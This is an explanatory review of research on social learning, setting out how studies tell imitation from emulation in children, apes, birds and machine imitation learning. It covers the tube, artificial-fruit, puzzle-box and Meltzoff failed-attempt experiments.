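# Copying actions and copying outcomes in children, apes and machines

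## What an observer can copy from a demonstration

*Avian Social Learning* (Lefebvre and Boogert, 2010) defines social learning as any process by which one individual, the demonstrator, makes another, the observer, more likely to learn what the demonstrator does. Psychologists have studied it in children and apes, and biologists in animals from starlings to marmosets. Engineers now train robots and computer programs on recordings of people at work.

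Much of this research concerns what the observer takes from the demonstration. An observer that does something resembling what it saw may have copied the demonstrator's movements, or it may have noticed only what changed in the world and found its own way to the same change. The two can look identical from outside. The difference matters for theories of culture. Some researchers think human techniques accumulate over generations only because people copy both a product and the detailed actions used to make it. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010) explain in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* that, if so, whether chimpanzees also copy actions bears on what separates human culture from ape traditions.

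### Four kinds of information in one jar

Suppose a woman opens a jar of gherkins in front of a child. She clamps the jar against her ribs with one arm, lays a tea towel over the lid and twists. The lid comes off and she takes out a gherkin. *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes* (Carpenter and Call, 2009) sorts what an observer could learn from such a scene into four kinds of information: actions, results, goals and context.

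Suppose a child watches a woman use a towel to open a jar. Her actions are the movements she makes, such as clamping, gripping and twisting. The result is the change in the world, here the lid coming off. Her goal is the state of affairs she is trying to bring about. This could be an open jar or, beyond that, a gherkin to eat, because goals nest, and an observer has to settle on one. She has the goal whether or not she reaches it. If the lid had stuck, the child would have seen the same grip and twist with no result, and could still have worked out what she was trying to do. The context is whatever in the circumstances bears on why she acted as she did. For example, she may have used the towel because her hands were wet, and a child with dry hands who notices this has a reason not to use one.

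Carpenter and Call's original scheme did not include context. They added it after work by the psychologist Harold Bekkering and colleagues on how children interpret what they see, and they argue that it can affect each of the other three elements: actions, results and goals. An animal that fishes for termites with a bendier stick than the demonstrator's has to adjust its movements, even if it is trying to copy them exactly. If the lid of the observer's box jams, copying the demonstrator's actions won't produce the same result. And someone who uses a rake to pull in rotten food probably wants something other than the food.

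As the rotten food example shows, the same pull on the same rake indicates different goals in different circumstances. Van Rooij, Haselager and Bekkering argue in *Goals are not implied by actions, but inferred from actions and contexts* that people therefore cannot recover an intention just by simulating the movement they see. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello used a game in which an adult makes a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. For some infants the mouse ends up in a toy house, and for others there is no house at the end. The hops are the same, but they look like a way of getting the mouse home when there is a house and like the whole point of the game when there isn't.

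Each of the four kinds can be divided further. "Action" can mean the general movement, its style, or which hand and fingers the demonstrator uses. An observer can reproduce an end state with or without learning how the object works. A goal can be the desired outcome, such as having the jar open, or the plan for achieving it, such as opening the jar by twisting. Carpenter and Call call the plan an intention.

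### Imitation and emulation

In the narrow sense that most of the experiments require, imitation means copying the form of the demonstrator's actions. Emulation means reproducing the result by whatever actions the observer prefers. If a demonstrator opens a jar by clamping it to her ribs and twisting the lid through a towel, a child who does the same is imitating, while a child who levers the lid off with a spoon is emulating.

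Carpenter and Call describe "imitation" as both a useful and a useless term, because everybody understands it immediately but people understand it differently. In its broadest sense, it covers any copying. Tennie and colleagues reserve it for copying bodily actions. Tomasello (2016), in *Cultural Learning Redux*, has a stricter requirement for what he calls imitative learning, in which the observer must attend to both the actions and the goal behind them; copying the movements without attending to the goal is only mimicking. Others care about novelty. According to *Did we find a copycat?*, a study of a domestic cat that had learned to copy her owner, some authors count repeating an action after seeing it as imitation, while others call it "response facilitation", and the choice seems to depend on how new or improbable the action is. That is hard to establish in an animal with a repertoire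 as wide as a cat's.

Carpenter and Call compare the traditional terms to chemical compounds and their own kinds of information to the elements. The main terms break down like this:

| What the observer takes up | Traditional term | With the jar |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | Mimicry | Makes the twisting movement, with no thought of opening anything |
| Result only | Emulation | Sees the lid come off, and gets it off with a spoon |
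| Goal only | Goal emulation | Sees a failed attempt, and opens the jar some other way |
| Action, result and goal | Imitative learning | Grips and twists in the same way, in order to open the jar |

Researchers who work with the elements of a demonstration don't have to label a whole species "imitators" or "emulators", because the same observer can attend to results on one trial and to actions on the next as it learns the task.

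Loose terminology also affects what experimenters record. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review of research on apes and children, criticizes studies of useless steps for usually recording whether participants performed the step while paying little attention to how they came to copy it. A child who taps a box because an adult tapped it has reproduced an event, the tap, but may not have copied the movement of the adult's arm.

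### Why a match is not enough

Carpenter and Call describe an incident at the Barcelona Zoo, where one of them was filming gorillas for a school project. A classmate said that a gorilla was imitating her and demonstrated by bobbing her head, after which the gorilla bobbed its own. This looked convincing, but the tape showed that the gorilla had started the exchange.

Researchers probably seldom mistake who copied whom, but they can much more easily credit an observer with copying more than it did. For example, in 1921 people in the small southern English town of Swaythling saw tits opening milk bottles, and over the next 25 years reports came in from hundreds of other places. Lefebvre and Boogert review the evidence for cultural transmission. The habit spread fast and across several countries, and the number of sites rose slowly and then steeply, as mathematical models of such transmission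 predict. But places near Swaythling did not reliably get the habit earlier than distant places, which should have happened if birds had passed it outward from a single origin.

A tit could learn to open bottles without copying another bird's actions. Tits peck and peel bark to find insects, with much the same technique, so many of them could have invented bottle-opening themselves. A tit might have drunk from a bottle that was already open, and learned about the cream without seeing another bird pierce the top. Or it might have watched a bird busy at a bottle, gone over to one, and worked out the rest alone. Some may have copied the peck itself. All these birds end up opening bottles in the same way, and Lefebvre and Boogert think the habit probably spread by several of these routes together.

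*Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) lists what an experimenter must rule out before calling a behavior imitation. The mere presence of another animal can speed up learning (social facilitation). Seeing another animal handle an object can draw the observer to that object (stimulus enhancement) or to a place (local enhancement). The observer may also learn how the object works, for instance that food appears when a lever moves. Psychologists call this affordance learning. The observer's success then counts as emulation, because it learned from the result.

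### Baselines, paired actions and ghosts

The most basic precaution is a no-demonstration baseline, in which animals or children attempt the task without having seen anyone solve it. Their success rate shows how often they find the solution without help. The other conditions have to match those of the demonstration trials, or the comparison is not very informative. Tennie and colleagues gave chimpanzees a narrow upright tube with a peanut at the bottom, and the apes could reach the peanut only by adding water until it floated up. In the baseline trials, each ape first spent five minutes in the next cage, in full view of the tube, because apes in the demonstration conditions would also have to wait and look. A good baseline lets an experimenter tell that a demonstration helped, but not how it helped.

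Experimenters use a two-action test to find out whether observers copied the demonstrator's action. Two groups watch a demonstrator get the same result from the same object in different ways, and the experimenter records whether each group then favours the method it saw. Lefebvre and Boogert describe an experiment by Fawcett and colleagues in which a trained starling got food from a box either by pushing a plug down into it or by pulling the plug out. Zentall's version, with pigeons, uses a metal plate near the floor, which the demonstrator either pecks or steps on. He points out that each group serves as a control for the other. Both groups had company, saw an interesting object in use and could learn that moving it brings food, so none of these factors can explain a difference in the methods they use.

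A difference between birds that saw a box's stopper pushed and birds that saw it pulled does not show that both groups copied. Perhaps budgerigars prefer to push anyway, and only the birds that saw pulling learned anything. Mottley and Heyes (2003), in *Budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) Copy Virtual Demonstrators in a Two-Action Test*, therefore added a third group, which saw a bird feeding through the hole in the box but never saw it remove the stopper. If birds copy both pushing and pulling, this group's preference should fall between those of the other two.

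Mottley and Heyes also replaced the live demonstrator with a video, because a filmed bird does the same thing every time. Dawson and Foss had reported an early experiment of this type in 1965, with budgerigars that uncovered a food dish in one of three ways, but later researchers found it hard to repeat. Galef, Manzig and Field were among those who tried, and in *Imitation learning in budgerigars* (1986) they reported that their demonstrators varied a good deal in how they took the cover off.

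A deeper problem is that the two actions don't produce quite the same result, since a plug that goes down into a box has moved differently from one that comes up out of it. An observer that ignored the demonstrator's beak and saw only the plug go down would also push. Tennie and colleagues make this objection to a well-known chimpanzee experiment in which demonstrators either lifted or pushed a block, and they suggest the name "two-actions/two-results task" for such designs. The objection applies less to Zentall's metal plate than to the starlings' plug, because a beak and a foot have much the same effect on the plate.

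Researchers can test whether observers need to see a demonstrator's actions by using a ghost display, in which the object moves but nobody acts on it. *The Ghosts in the Computer*, a study of such displays with children, gives the usual description, that the event happens as if a ghost had done it. Fawcett and colleagues moved the starlings' plug with a fishing line while a bird sat in the demonstrator's compartment. In *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, researchers hung a hammer from clear fishing line outside the enclosure, raised it 50 to 80 centimetres above an anvil, and let it fall on a nut. Observers who learn as much from the ghost display as from a live demonstrator did not need to see the actions. If they learn only from the live demonstrator, seeing the actions may have been necessary.

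A ghost display takes away more than the actions, so their absence may not be what makes it hard to learn from. The fishing line that moves the object has no goal, and the observer often has no companion. Tennie and colleagues designed their peanut task to address this problem. In one condition, the observer watched another chimpanzee spit water into a tube until the peanut came within reach. In the other, a human poured water in from a bottle, and a second chimpanzee took the peanut. Both conditions included the result, a goal and another chimpanzee. In the second condition, the observer had no bottle and would have to bring the water by mouth, an action it had not seen, so copying actions could not explain its success.

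Researchers can demonstrate actions that have no result worth copying. *Third-party imitation is not restricted to humans*, a study of macaws, used arbitrary movements that served no goal, with vocalisations as the one exception. The demonstrator earned rewards for performing them, which may have motivated the watching birds, but a macaw would not know which movement to make from motivation alone.

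### Demonstrations as data

Cakmak, DePalma and colleagues (2010) built these distinctions into a robot, with stimulus enhancement, emulation, mimicking and imitation as four separate mechanisms. More often, a demonstration in machine learning is just a recorded list of pairs (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂) and so on, where each o is an observation, such as a camera image, and each a is the demonstrator's action at that moment, such as a turn of the wrist. A policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps observations to actions. A reward is a number that scores how good a situation or an action is. It expresses a goal in a form that a machine can compute with, such as 1 if the lid is off the jar and 0 otherwise.

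A designer can use the recording to train a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the observation, a method called behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift in robotics towards models that learn to map sensor readings directly to actions. Alternatively, the designer can use inverse reinforcement learning to search for a reward that would make the recorded behaviour a sensible choice, then let the machine find its own way of earning that reward. Engineers call both approaches "imitation learning", but the second is closer to what psychologists call goal emulation, because the machine pursues an inferred goal by its own means.

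## The rake and the tube: chimpanzees and children shown actions, results or both

In *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees*, Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello (1993) gave a two-action test to chimpanzees and two-year-old children. They placed something desirable out of reach and supplied a rakelike tool. One group of each species watched a woman use the tool in one way, another group watched her use it in a different way, and a third saw no demonstration. The rake worked better with its prongs pointing up than down, and one of the demonstrations included flipping it over.

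The children used whichever method they had seen. The chimpanzees behaved the same in both groups, whichever method the woman had shown them. They did better than chimpanzees that had seen nobody use the rake, so they had learned something from watching. Nagell and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees had attended to how the tool works and what it achieves, while the children had attended to what the woman did with it.

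But every demonstration with the rake showed an action and its result together. A chimpanzee may have learned all it needed from watching the food slide towards the woman, in which case it had no reason to look at her hands. The experiment could not show what a chimpanzee would have done after seeing only the actions or only the result.

### A tube with two ways in

Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005), in *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*, used a plastic tube to distinguish copying results from copying actions. They lightly glued two 10-centimetre lengths of pipe end to end and put a cap on each end of the joined tube, giving it a dumbbell shape. To open it, an ape or child could take off a cap by twisting or pulling it, or break the tube in the middle by bending it or hitting it against the floor. The experimenters could therefore see which result an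 observer had reproduced from where the tube opened, and which action from how the observer opened it.

There were four conditions, and each ape or child took part in only one.

| Condition | What the observer saw | Chimpanzees | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | A demonstrator opening two tubes | 13 | 12 |
| Action only | A demonstrator trying and failing to open a tube | 12 | 12 |
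| End state only | Two tubes lying open, with nobody handling them | 12 | 12 |
| Baseline | Nothing | 13 | 12 |

In the first three conditions, about half the observers saw the version with the caps and the rest saw the version with the middle. The full demonstration should help both observers that copy actions and observers that copy results. The action-only condition should also help those that copy actions, and the end-state condition should help those that copy results.

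The chimpanzees watched other chimpanzees, mostly two dominant females that the researchers had trained on tubes that opened in only one way. In the action-only condition, the demonstrators had to try to open a tube and fail, so the researchers glued the caps on and used a single uncut pipe with a groove around the middle to look like the join. When their usual action failed, the demonstrators also tried others, which made this demonstration messier than the researchers wanted. Each observer then had three minutes alone with a tube that would open in either place, and got a second tube if it opened the first.

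A chimpanzee with a new tube will pull and bite at it whether or not it has seen anyone else do so, so its actions can match a demonstrator's by chance. To estimate how often this happens, Call and colleagues compared the actions of chimpanzees that had seen no demonstrator with 100 random reshufflings of the demonstrators' actions, and used the median rate of agreement as the chance level.

Most chimpanzees in every condition, including the baseline, opened the tube. What they had seen affected where they opened it. Those that had found open tubes tended to open theirs in the same place, while those that had watched a failure tended to use the other place. For example, a chimpanzee that saw a failed attempt to remove the caps was likely to break the tube in the middle. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two groups only about 15 times in 1,000. The full-demonstration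 group fell in between and did not differ reliably from either.

The chimpanzees' actions rarely matched the demonstrators'. Two of the ten that opened the tube after a full demonstration used the demonstrator's action, as did one of the eight that opened it after an action-only demonstration. The estimated rate of chance matches among chimpanzees that had seen only the open tubes was about the same.

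A more lenient count included any attempt at the demonstrator's action, successful or not. By that count, 48% of the chimpanzees in the first three conditions matched, compared with 15.4% in the baseline. Copying need not explain this difference, because the chimpanzees in one of the three conditions, the end state, saw no action to copy and matched about as often as the others. Call and colleagues suggest that once a chimpanzee knows the tube can open, it becomes more likely to try the actions that open tubes, whoever it has watched.

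The children were about two and a half years old and came from daycare centres in Leipzig. They had a smaller, lighter tube, and a woman demonstrated, always using the same action for a given part of it. She twisted the caps with large wrist movements, or pushed the middle up with her thumbs until it broke. Neither style was necessary to open the tube. In the action-only condition she tried five times, grunting and looking frustrated.

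Children opened the tube more often when they had seen the demonstrator handle it, and her failures helped them as much as her successes. Seeing open tubes on the floor made little difference. The children opened the tube in the place they had been shown only about half the time, mainly because they did not like breaking things. Only one child broke the tube in the middle, although several of those who had seen it done tentatively tried to before taking off a cap. Call and colleagues therefore counted attempts, and report that 14 of 15 children (93%) copied the action they had seen.

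That figure makes the evidence for copying look stronger than it is, because it leaves out seven children who saw the woman act and then neither bent nor twisted the tube. When they are included, 14 of 22 children matched her, against 8 of 24 who had not seen her act, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. Twisting is also weak evidence of copying, because 13 of the 24 children who had seen no action twisted the tube. Bending is better evidence, because five of the twelve children who had seen bending bent the tube, compared with one of the 24 who had seen no action and none of the ten who had seen twisting. The children do seem to have copied, but the evidence for this comes from only a handful of them.

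Call and colleagues argue that these children copied the movement of the hands rather than that of the tube. Twisting a loose cap makes it spin, so children could have been copying the spin, but the caps in the action-only condition were glued and didn't spin. Children copied just as much there, with seven of eleven matching in each of the two conditions.

### How well the two tests matched

The biggest problem with the comparison is that the tube was too easy for the chimpanzees, as Call and colleagues acknowledge. An animal that can already open a tube has little to gain from watching how someone else does it. The children found the task harder, so they had more reason to follow the woman. The results could therefore reflect how hard the task was for each species rather than how each species learns.

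The chimpanzees and children also differed in age. The chimpanzees were 4 to 40 years old, with an average age of 11.5, and most were adults or nearly so. Older children may pay more attention to results than two-year-olds do, so Call and colleagues suggest testing young chimpanzees before attributing the contrast to species.

Either choice of demonstrator has a drawback. Nagell and colleagues used a human for both species, which kept the demonstration constant but gave the chimpanzees a demonstrator with a different body. Call and colleagues gave each species a demonstrator of its own kind, but the chimpanzee demonstrators varied their actions, while the woman who demonstrated for the children never did and also made sure that the children were watching.

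A less serious worry is that a chimpanzee that can see fruit might attend to it and ignore everything else. Half the chimpanzees' tubes were transparent with fruit inside and half were opaque and empty, and the type of tube had no effect on how often the chimpanzees reproduced the result. By the second tube, however, they were more likely to open one with visible fruit. The children, who had toy cars instead of fruit, also opened the transparent tubes more often.

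Researchers can deal with task difficulty by using many tasks. In *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*, Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010) suggest that copying is useful only within a "copying zone". If a task is too easy, the observer ignores the demonstration, and if it is too hard, the demonstration doesn't help. Because nobody knows in advance where this zone lies for a given species, the team built eight puzzle boxes of varying difficulty for each species. Each box opened in two ways. On one, for example, a transparent door over the reward could slide along a track or lift like a trapdoor. The team tested 74 two-year-old children and 36 apes (21 chimpanzees, and the rest bonobos, gorillas and orangutans). The conditions followed the same plan as the tube experiment.

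The children showed evidence of copying actions, goals and results on their first trial. The apes also did some copying, but it appeared only when the researchers averaged over trials. The difference between children and apes held up across boxes that varied in difficulty, so it probably wasn't due to one easy object, which answers part of the complaint about the tube. But the difference is in how much and how reliably they copy, so it doesn't divide neatly into apes that copy results and children who copy actions.

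In *Push or pull* (2006), by Tennie, Call and Tomasello, the apes seemed to copy nothing. Apes of all four kinds and children between one and two years old watched a demonstrator open a box by pushing or pulling its door, or watched the door swing open by itself in either direction. Most of the apes opened the box, including those in the baseline, and neither the demonstrator's action nor the door's movement affected how they did it. The demonstrator's action influenced 18-month-old children, while both the action and the door's movement influenced 24-month-olds. The older children could therefore use either source of information, so they were not simply copying actions. The apes' results are harder to interpret, because most of the apes didn't need help to open the box.

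### Artificial fruit and chains of chimpanzees

Other experiments have found that chimpanzees do follow the method they see. The best known early one is Whiten, Custance and colleagues' *Imitative learning of artificial fruit processing in children (homo sapiens) and chimpanzees* (1996). The "fruit" was a box with food inside and three fastenings, which stood in for the husks and shells that wild primates have to open. Each fastening came off in two ways, and each observer saw only one of them. Children aged two to four imitated on two of the fastenings, though they also got the demonstrated results in ways of their own. The chimpanzees relied more on their own techniques, but they imitated parts of the method for one fastening. Some that had seen the demonstrator twist a bolt while taking it out twisted it too, although the bolt would come out without twisting.

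A later experiment produced much more consistent matching. Horner, Whiten and colleagues (2006), in *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains*, used a box whose small door could lift up or slide to the right. They trained a high-ranking female in one group of chimpanzees to lift the door and a female in another group to slide it. In each group, a second chimpanzee watched the trained female, then tried the box alone. Once it had taken food out ten times, it became the demonstrator for a third, and so on.

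The lifting method passed along a chain of six chimpanzees, and the sliding method passed along a chain of five. When they tried the box alone, all the chimpanzees in both chains used only their own group's method. The only lapse was during a demonstration, when one animal in the sliding chain lifted the door once. The next chimpanzee saw this but only ever slid the door. Four coders who did not know the chimpanzees could assign each one to the right chain from a short video clip.

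Chimpanzees could discover both methods on their own. Of six that worked on the box without a demonstration, two discovered lifting, one discovered sliding, and three never opened it. A female in the lifting group became an accidental control when she pushed the demonstrator away before seeing her open the door, and then discovered sliding herself. If the chimpanzees in the chains had each discovered a method individually, both lifting and sliding should have appeared in both chains.

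Horner and colleagues ran the same test with three-year-olds in Scottish play schools, in two chains of eight. Every child used the method that had started their chain. Of 15 children who saw no demonstration, eight opened the door without a hint, four by each method. Children and chimpanzees did not differ on this task.

Unlike the apes in *Push or pull*, these chimpanzees followed the direction of a door. Horner and colleagues' box was harder and may have fallen inside the copying zone, since half the chimpanzees without a demonstrator failed to open it. Their observers also sat in the same room as the demonstrator, saw the door open between one and 24 times, and in some pairs put a hand on the door or on the demonstrator's hand as it moved. Horner and colleagues consider this closeness important. They note that 14 of 22 earlier experiments in a recent review had used human demonstrators,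 and they doubt that humans work as well as chimpanzees.

### The door, the bolt and the hand

Like the starlings' plug, the chimpanzees' door moved differently with each method, so an observer could match the demonstrator by copying the door's movement alone. The same applies to the bolt in the artificial fruit, because an observer that wants the bolt to turn as it comes out has to twist it. Michael Tomasello made this objection soon after the fruit experiment, suggesting that the chimpanzees had learned only that the bolt could turn.

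Researchers call this kind of copying object movement re-enactment. The observer copies the path an object takes as well as where it finishes. This can pass a technique down a chain as faithfully as imitation would, so although the chains are good evidence that chimpanzees can maintain a tradition, they reveal little about what each chimpanzee copied. Horner and colleagues leave open whether their chimpanzees imitated or emulated, and add that some may have been able to find either method themselves and settled on the one they saw.

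Stoinski and colleagues gave gorillas a similar fruit. The gorillas copied whether the bolts went towards them or away, but not whether the demonstrator poked or twisted the bolts. One would expect this of an animal that watches the object. But the gorillas also copied whether the demonstrator twisted a pin or pulled it straight out, even though the demonstrator's hand hid the pin as it turned. Those who argue that apes can imitate think the gorillas were copying the hand, since it was nearly all they could see.

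Ghost displays, in which the object moves on its own, have produced mixed evidence. Tennie, Greve and colleagues describe two studies by Hopper and her colleagues. In the 2007 study, chimpanzees copied after watching another chimpanzee but not after a ghost display. In the 2008 study, they did some copying after a ghost display, but less than after a full demonstration. These results count against the idea that object movement explains all of the copying, but they don't establish imitation, because a ghost display removes more than the demonstrator's actions.

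### Gestures with no object to copy

Another approach is to demonstrate an action that moves no object. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012), in *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, did this with wild-born chimpanzees rescued from traders and living at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. They trained a dominant male, Mawa, to perform particular actions for food while others watched. In the first tests he directed an action at an apparatus, which gave out the food without moving. Later he directed actions at a human to beg. Observers also got food if they performed the same action.

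The researchers started with an action the chimpanzees already knew, so an observing chimpanzee only had to recognise it and use it in a new setting. All but one failed, and the one that succeeded then failed to copy a novel action in several settings.

This is the most direct evidence that ordinary chimpanzees do not copy the form of an action, because there was no door or bolt whose movement they could follow. But the situation is odd for a chimpanzee, because there is no visible reason why gesturing at an unmoving box should produce food. An animal might well see the gesture and not think it worth trying. Tennie and colleagues accept that apes may lack the motivation, the skill or both.

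Some apes can copy actions to some extent. Custance, Whiten and Bard trained two young chimpanzees to copy on the command "do this", then tested them on 48 actions, such as touching the back of the head. Independent coders recognised copies of 13 of the actions in one chimpanzee and 17 in the other. These results may still overstate what apes can do. Tennie and colleagues cite a study by Byrne and Tanner of a nursery-raised gorilla whose earlier behaviour was unusually well documented. By the usual standards she had copied novel actions, but the records showed that she had done all of them before. She may have responded to each demonstration with the most similar action she already used.

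"Enculturated" apes, which grow up in close daily contact with humans, copy actions on objects better than apes raised by their mothers. Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Kruger established this in a comparison of the two groups. However, the mother-raised apes knew the human testers less well and had not been trained to understand the instruction to copy, so some of the gap may come from the test rather than their upbringing.

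Researchers disagree about which apes to compare with children. Tennie and colleagues prefer apes without a human upbringing, because no wild ape has one. Others answer that captive apes miss much of what a wild infant experiences, and that life with humans may make up for some of it. The children in these experiments are also enculturated, since they grew up among adults who show them how things work, unlike a chimpanzee raised by its mother in a research centre. The experiments therefore compare two species that also had very different upbringings, and no one has found a way to control for that difference.

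### Know-how that no ape invents alone

The more recent argument is about know-how, meaning how to do or make something rather than where to do it or what to use. Tennie, Snyder and Planer (2025) set out the sceptical position in *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying*. They accept that apes learn a great deal from each other about where to go and which objects deserve attention. They think apes then mostly work out the technique themselves, or that seeing a technique triggers one the observer could have developed anyway, much as one person's laughter sets off another's. They call what an individual could in principle invent alone its "zone of latent solutions". *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to ape traditions.

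The sceptics' view makes the testable prediction that chimpanzees should not learn from each other a skill that none of them could invent. A chain of chimpanzees that faithfully passes on one method does not contradict this prediction, because chimpanzees without a demonstrator discovered both lifting and sliding.

Koops and her colleagues reported in 2022 that wild chimpanzees in their field experiments did not invent nut cracking with stones. Tennie and Call objected that the animals were unmotivated and mostly the wrong age, since chimpanzees learn nut cracking during a sensitive period in youth. In *Appropriate knowledge of wild chimpanzee behavior (‘know-what’) and field experimental protocols* (2023), Koops, Biro and colleagues stood by their conclusion that nut cracking is not a latent solution, meaning a behaviour that chimpanzees can develop without copying it. The critics replied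 in 2024 that only one of the animals that came into contact with the equipment was at the best age to learn, and they called for more data.

Van Leeuwen, Detroy and colleagues (2024) published a stronger test the same year in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. They gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, a puzzle box that required a sequence of steps, along with everything needed to work it. In three months no chimpanzee solved it. They then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to operate the box. To check whether these 14 had learned from others, they used network-based diffusion analysis, which tests whether a skill spreads along the connections between individuals.

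The three months of failure make this much better evidence than a small control group could provide, because at least one of the 66 chimpanzees should have found the solution if it were easy to find. Sceptics can still reply that a chimpanzee that sees the box produce a reward learns that the box is worth the effort and which parts matter, and may then work out the rest itself. The long exposure makes that less likely, because the animals already had the box and the materials in front of them, but it does not rule it out.

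Van Leeuwen also cautions, in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics*, that this is only one study and that humans are much more inclined to learn from others. He says that people readily take up behaviour that seems to have no purpose and chimpanzees mostly do not, although this doesn't mean that they can't.

After the puzzle-box study, the sceptics Tennie, Snyder and Planer still held in 2025 that apes rarely, if ever, spontaneously learn know-how that no individual could realistically invent. Because they say "rarely", van Leeuwen's 14 chimpanzees could be exceptions. The three researchers also count some emulation as know-how copying, because an observer can sometimes work out a method from its results. A chimpanzee could therefore learn a new technique by watching what happens to each part of a box in turn, without copying the demonstrator's hand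 movements.

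## Failed and accidental acts: copying what someone was trying to do

A failed attempt, such as twisting a jar lid that stays stuck, lets an observer see the goal without seeing the result. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), the developmental psychologist Andrew Meltzoff used such failures to test whether children too young to explain themselves can tell what an adult is trying to do.

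### Five toys and a slipping hand

Meltzoff tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys made in his laboratory, so no child could have played with them before. One toy was a dumbbell made of two wooden cubes, each with a plastic tube attached. One tube fitted inside the other so tightly that separating them took a hard pull. The other toys were a box with a recessed button that sounded a buzzer when pushed with a stick, a nylon loop that could hang on a prong, a string of beads that fitted into a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole that went over a short dowel.

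The children were in four groups of ten. One group watched an adult complete each act three times. Another watched him try each act three times and fail. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, and his stick landed to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. He dropped the loop beside the prong and the beads beside the cylinder. He showed no sign of failure in his face or words. A third group saw him handle the toys for just as long without attempting any of these acts. For example, he pushed the ends of the dumbbell inwards. The last group saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

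Children who had seen only failures completed the act in 40 of 50 trials (80%), and those who had seen successes did so in 38 of 50 (76%). The rate was 24% among children who had seen nothing and 20% among those who had watched the unrelated handling. Practice with earlier toys does not explain the difference, because eight of the ten children in each of the first two groups completed the act with the first toy, compared with five of the 20 in the other two. The children who had seen failures did not find the act by trial and error either, since they took about five seconds on average, against four for those who had seen it completed.

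These children had no result to copy, since the dumbbell had stayed in one piece and the beads had ended up on the table. If they had copied the adult's movements, they would have dropped the beads on the table too. Children of this age do sometimes copy pointless movements: nine of the ten who saw the unrelated handling reproduced at least one of the adult's movements, while only two of the other 30 children made any of those movements. The children who saw failures were not just continuing a pattern either, because after a stick has missed to the left, to the right and too high, it could just as well miss too low next time.

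A child might still have tried to copy the failed attempt and succeeded by accident. This is most plausible with the dumbbell, because a child who copies the pull and happens to keep hold of both ends will separate it. Meltzoff thinks accidents are unlikely to explain the results. For example, missing the dowel with the plastic square was easier than fitting the square over it. And when children's hands slipped off the dumbbell, they pulled again, harder, until it came apart.

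### The machine that slipped

Meltzoff then showed the dumbbell to 60 more children of the same age. Half watched a woman's hands slip off it. The other half watched a device with two mechanical arms ending in pincers, which gripped the dumbbell, pulled outwards and slid off. A light spring closed the pincers as they came free, as a person's fingers would close. Of the children who had watched the woman, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. Both groups watched closely, and neither seemed frightened.

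Meltzoff concluded that the movements alone did not suggest pulling the dumbbell apart, and that 18-month-olds see goals in what people do but not in what things do. However, no child saw the machine succeed, so children of this age may just be less inclined to copy a machine, even one that succeeds. How children see a failure can matter even when the goal stays the same. In *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation* (2012), Bellagamba, Laghi and colleagues found that 18- and 24-month-olds seldom completed failed acts they had watched on video. The children who did better tended to share more attention with the experimenter while they watched together.

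Meltzoff cautions that a child may see that pulling is *for* getting the dumbbell apart without thinking that the adult has anything in mind. He also borrows the philosopher John Searle's distinction between a prior intention, which someone forms before acting, and an intention in action, which is part of doing something on purpose. Meltzoff thinks 18-month-olds may grasp intentions in action but doubts that they think about prior intentions.

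### What the toys themselves suggest

The main rival explanation is that the children learned about the toys rather than about the adult, which is called affordance learning. A failed attempt to hang a loop on a prong brings the loop up to the prong, and a child watching may notice that the loop fits over it. The unrelated handling was a poor control for this because the adult slid the loop past the prong and dropped the beads well away from the cylinder, whereas in the failed attempts the beads touched the cylinder's rim before they fell.

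Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, tested this explanation with copies of Meltzoff's toys and two new conditions. In one, the infants saw each toy before and after the act, but a cardboard screen hid the act. They might see the beads on the table and then, when the screen was removed, in the cylinder. In the other, used only in the second experiment, the experimenter held the parts of the toy about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and then put them back. The dumbbell was already in one piece, so he held it still. Each condition had ten infants, whose average age was 19 months in the first experiment and 17 months in the second.

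| What the infants saw | Meltzoff | Huang and colleagues, first experiment | Huang and colleagues, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempt | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Toy before and after only | not tested | 48% | 39% |
| Parts held close together | not tested | not tested | 48% |
| Unrelated handling | 20% | 25% | not tested |
| Nothing | 24% | not tested | not tested |

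The figures give the share of trials in which infants completed the act within 20 seconds. Infants who had seen a failed attempt did no better than those who had seen how the toy looked before and after the act, or had seen its parts held close together. Huang and colleagues also recorded what each infant did first. After a completed act, about 60% of these first actions were correct. After a failed attempt, the figure was 32% in the first experiment and 24% in the second. Huang and colleagues suggest that these infants discovered what the toy could do while exploring it. If they had known what the adult wanted, they would probably have done it straight away.

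This weakens Meltzoff's conclusion, but the new conditions also have problems. In the first experiment, infants who saw the toy before and after did not do reliably better than those who saw the unrelated handling, so it isn't clear that they learned much. The second experiment had no unrelated-handling group, and the overall difference between its four groups fell just short of statistical significance. With ten infants in a group, a real advantage for failed attempts could easily have gone undetected. Huang and colleagues also got a much lower rate after failed attempts than Meltzoff did. They attribute this partly to stricter scoring, but they can't rule out that they performed the failures differently. If their failures were less convincing, the infants had less evidence of what the adult was trying to do.

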